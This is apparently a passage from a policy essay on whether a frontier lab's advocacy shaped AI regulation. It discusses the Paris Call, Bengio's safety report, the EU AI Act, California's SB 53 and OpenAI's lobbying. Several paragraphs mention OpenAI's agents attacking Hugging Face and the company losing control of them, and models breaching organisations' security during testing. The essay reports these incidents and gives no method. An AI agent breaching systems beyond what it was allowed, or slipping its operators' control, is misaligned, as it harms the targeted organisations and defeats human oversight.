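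The Dutch text of the Paris Call lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration had no means of enforcement. *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) is voluntary and builds partly on commitments, also voluntary, that 16 labs made in Seoul in 2024.

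### People without frontier models

People can get a hearing without running a frontier lab. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, spoke before Altman at the Security Council, and Altman said he largely agreed with him. The Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi had briefed the Council a year earlier, in a speech published as *A Call for Expanding the AI Frontier for All* (Choi, 2025). Both are eminent researchers, so their appearances show that scientific standing can also get someone a hearing, but not that an ordinary campaigner could get one.

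The record on agendas is mixed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter to ask labs to pause for six months, and no major lab did. A one-sentence statement on extinction risk that May had more effect on what leaders discussed. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament that September. A nonprofit, the Center for AI Safety, organised the statement, but it attracted press coverage partly because Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed it.

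Bengio has had a more lasting influence as chair of the International AI Safety Report. Governments agreed to commission it at Britain's AI summit in November 2023, and about 100 experts wrote the first full edition, published in January 2025. It summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. It makes no policy recommendations, but it gives officials a common account of the facts that no company wrote.

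Legislators working with outside groups have had the most effect on policy. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it became law in 2024. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Bengio, a scientist without a frontier lab, also chaired one of the groups that drafted the code of practice explaining how to comply. OpenAI has signed the code.

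California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. It requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, and it forbids them to punish whistleblowers. Fines run up to $1 million per violation. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and its sponsors included Encode, a small youth-founded advocacy group. The bill also drew on a report by academics whom Governor Gavin Newsom had asked for advice after vetoing an earlier bill.

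These groups and legislators have done much more than OpenAI to change what developers are required to do. That counts against the technical leadership clause, but the clause is about advocacy alone, and neither law came from advocacy alone. Anthropic, another frontier company, helped in California by endorsing SB 53 shortly before the legislature passed it, and several labs gave their views on the European code.

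The clause also raises the question of whether advocacy would be enough. Both laws were in force in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and neither prevented the attack. They require plans, tests and reports, but set no capability level at which a developer must stop. A defender of the clause can reasonably say that outside pressure has produced useful laws that still fall well short of what the danger requires. OpenAI's own efforts have not closed that gap, and no government has yet backed its later proposal for shared limits.

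### Borrowed attention

Advocates might have achieved much less without the attention that frontier products drew. Blumenthal opened the 2023 hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The March letter asked labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released eight days earlier.

The EU AI Act is the best case for comparison because it began before ChatGPT. The Commission's 2021 draft concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had very little on general-purpose models. Campaigners and some governments were pressing to include general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, but the rules for the most capable models took shape in 2023, when ChatGPT was widely discussed. Products like ChatGPT probably made it much easier to adopt what advocates had proposed.

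Advocates of regulation now also cite the labs' failures. On 16 September 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies wrote to the Senate that the summer's incidents and several whistleblowers' accounts demanded a strong response (ARI, 2026). They asked for mandatory government standards and compulsory independent audits. KQED reports that labs were facing pressure from lawmakers and experts to slow down while they built guardrails. OpenAI added to that pressure by losing control of its agents, which is not the kind of influence its Charter describes.

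This dependence on frontier products gives the clause only limited support. It shows that somebody had to build impressive or alarming systems before governments would act, but the builder did not have to care about safety. A chatbot from Google or Meta would have caught the public's attention just as well. A defender of the clause has to identify something that officials could learn only from a developer that wanted good rules.

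### Knowledge and interest

There is some evidence that frontier developers notice policy needs that officials who see only finished products could easily miss. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring developers to promptly notify, in writing, any organisation whose security their models breach during testing. OpenAI knew from experience why such a rule was necessary. Lehane also argued that monitoring inside the labs was the most urgent subject for new standards.

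Critics object that a company's policy advice favours its own interests. Lehane writes that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, has accused the company of using intimidation to undermine the bill while legislators were still debating it. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that he also said OpenAI used its legal battle with Musk as a pretext to target critics. Calvin had campaigned for the bill, so he is not neutral, but OpenAI can't take much credit for a law that it supported late and that others had to push through.

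The second example is Brockman's use of his own money to help fund Leading the Future, a political group that campaigns against state AI rules. The group has opposed Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act, which OpenAI lists among the laws it has supported. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* suggests that the two positions are consistent if what matters is which state rules pass. A legislator deciding whether to trust OpenAI's advice might reasonably find this confusing.

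A proposal that serves OpenAI's interests can also be good policy. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* asks for a clear and predictable federal review so that safety evaluation does not become an "unpredictable bottleneck". The company would profit from faster approvals, but defenders against cyberattacks would also get better tools sooner. To judge such a proposal, officials need to know how long a serious evaluation takes, and if they ask the developer, they are relying on the party that wants to launch.

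CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent suggests that officials need access to frontier models more than they need a frontier company's opinions. CAISI's testers used their own skills and the access OpenAI gave them to find flaws that OpenAI had missed. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) reports that Congress had yet to enact any federal framework. Until it does, officials depend on developers' willingness to give them access, and OpenAI has been willing since 2023.
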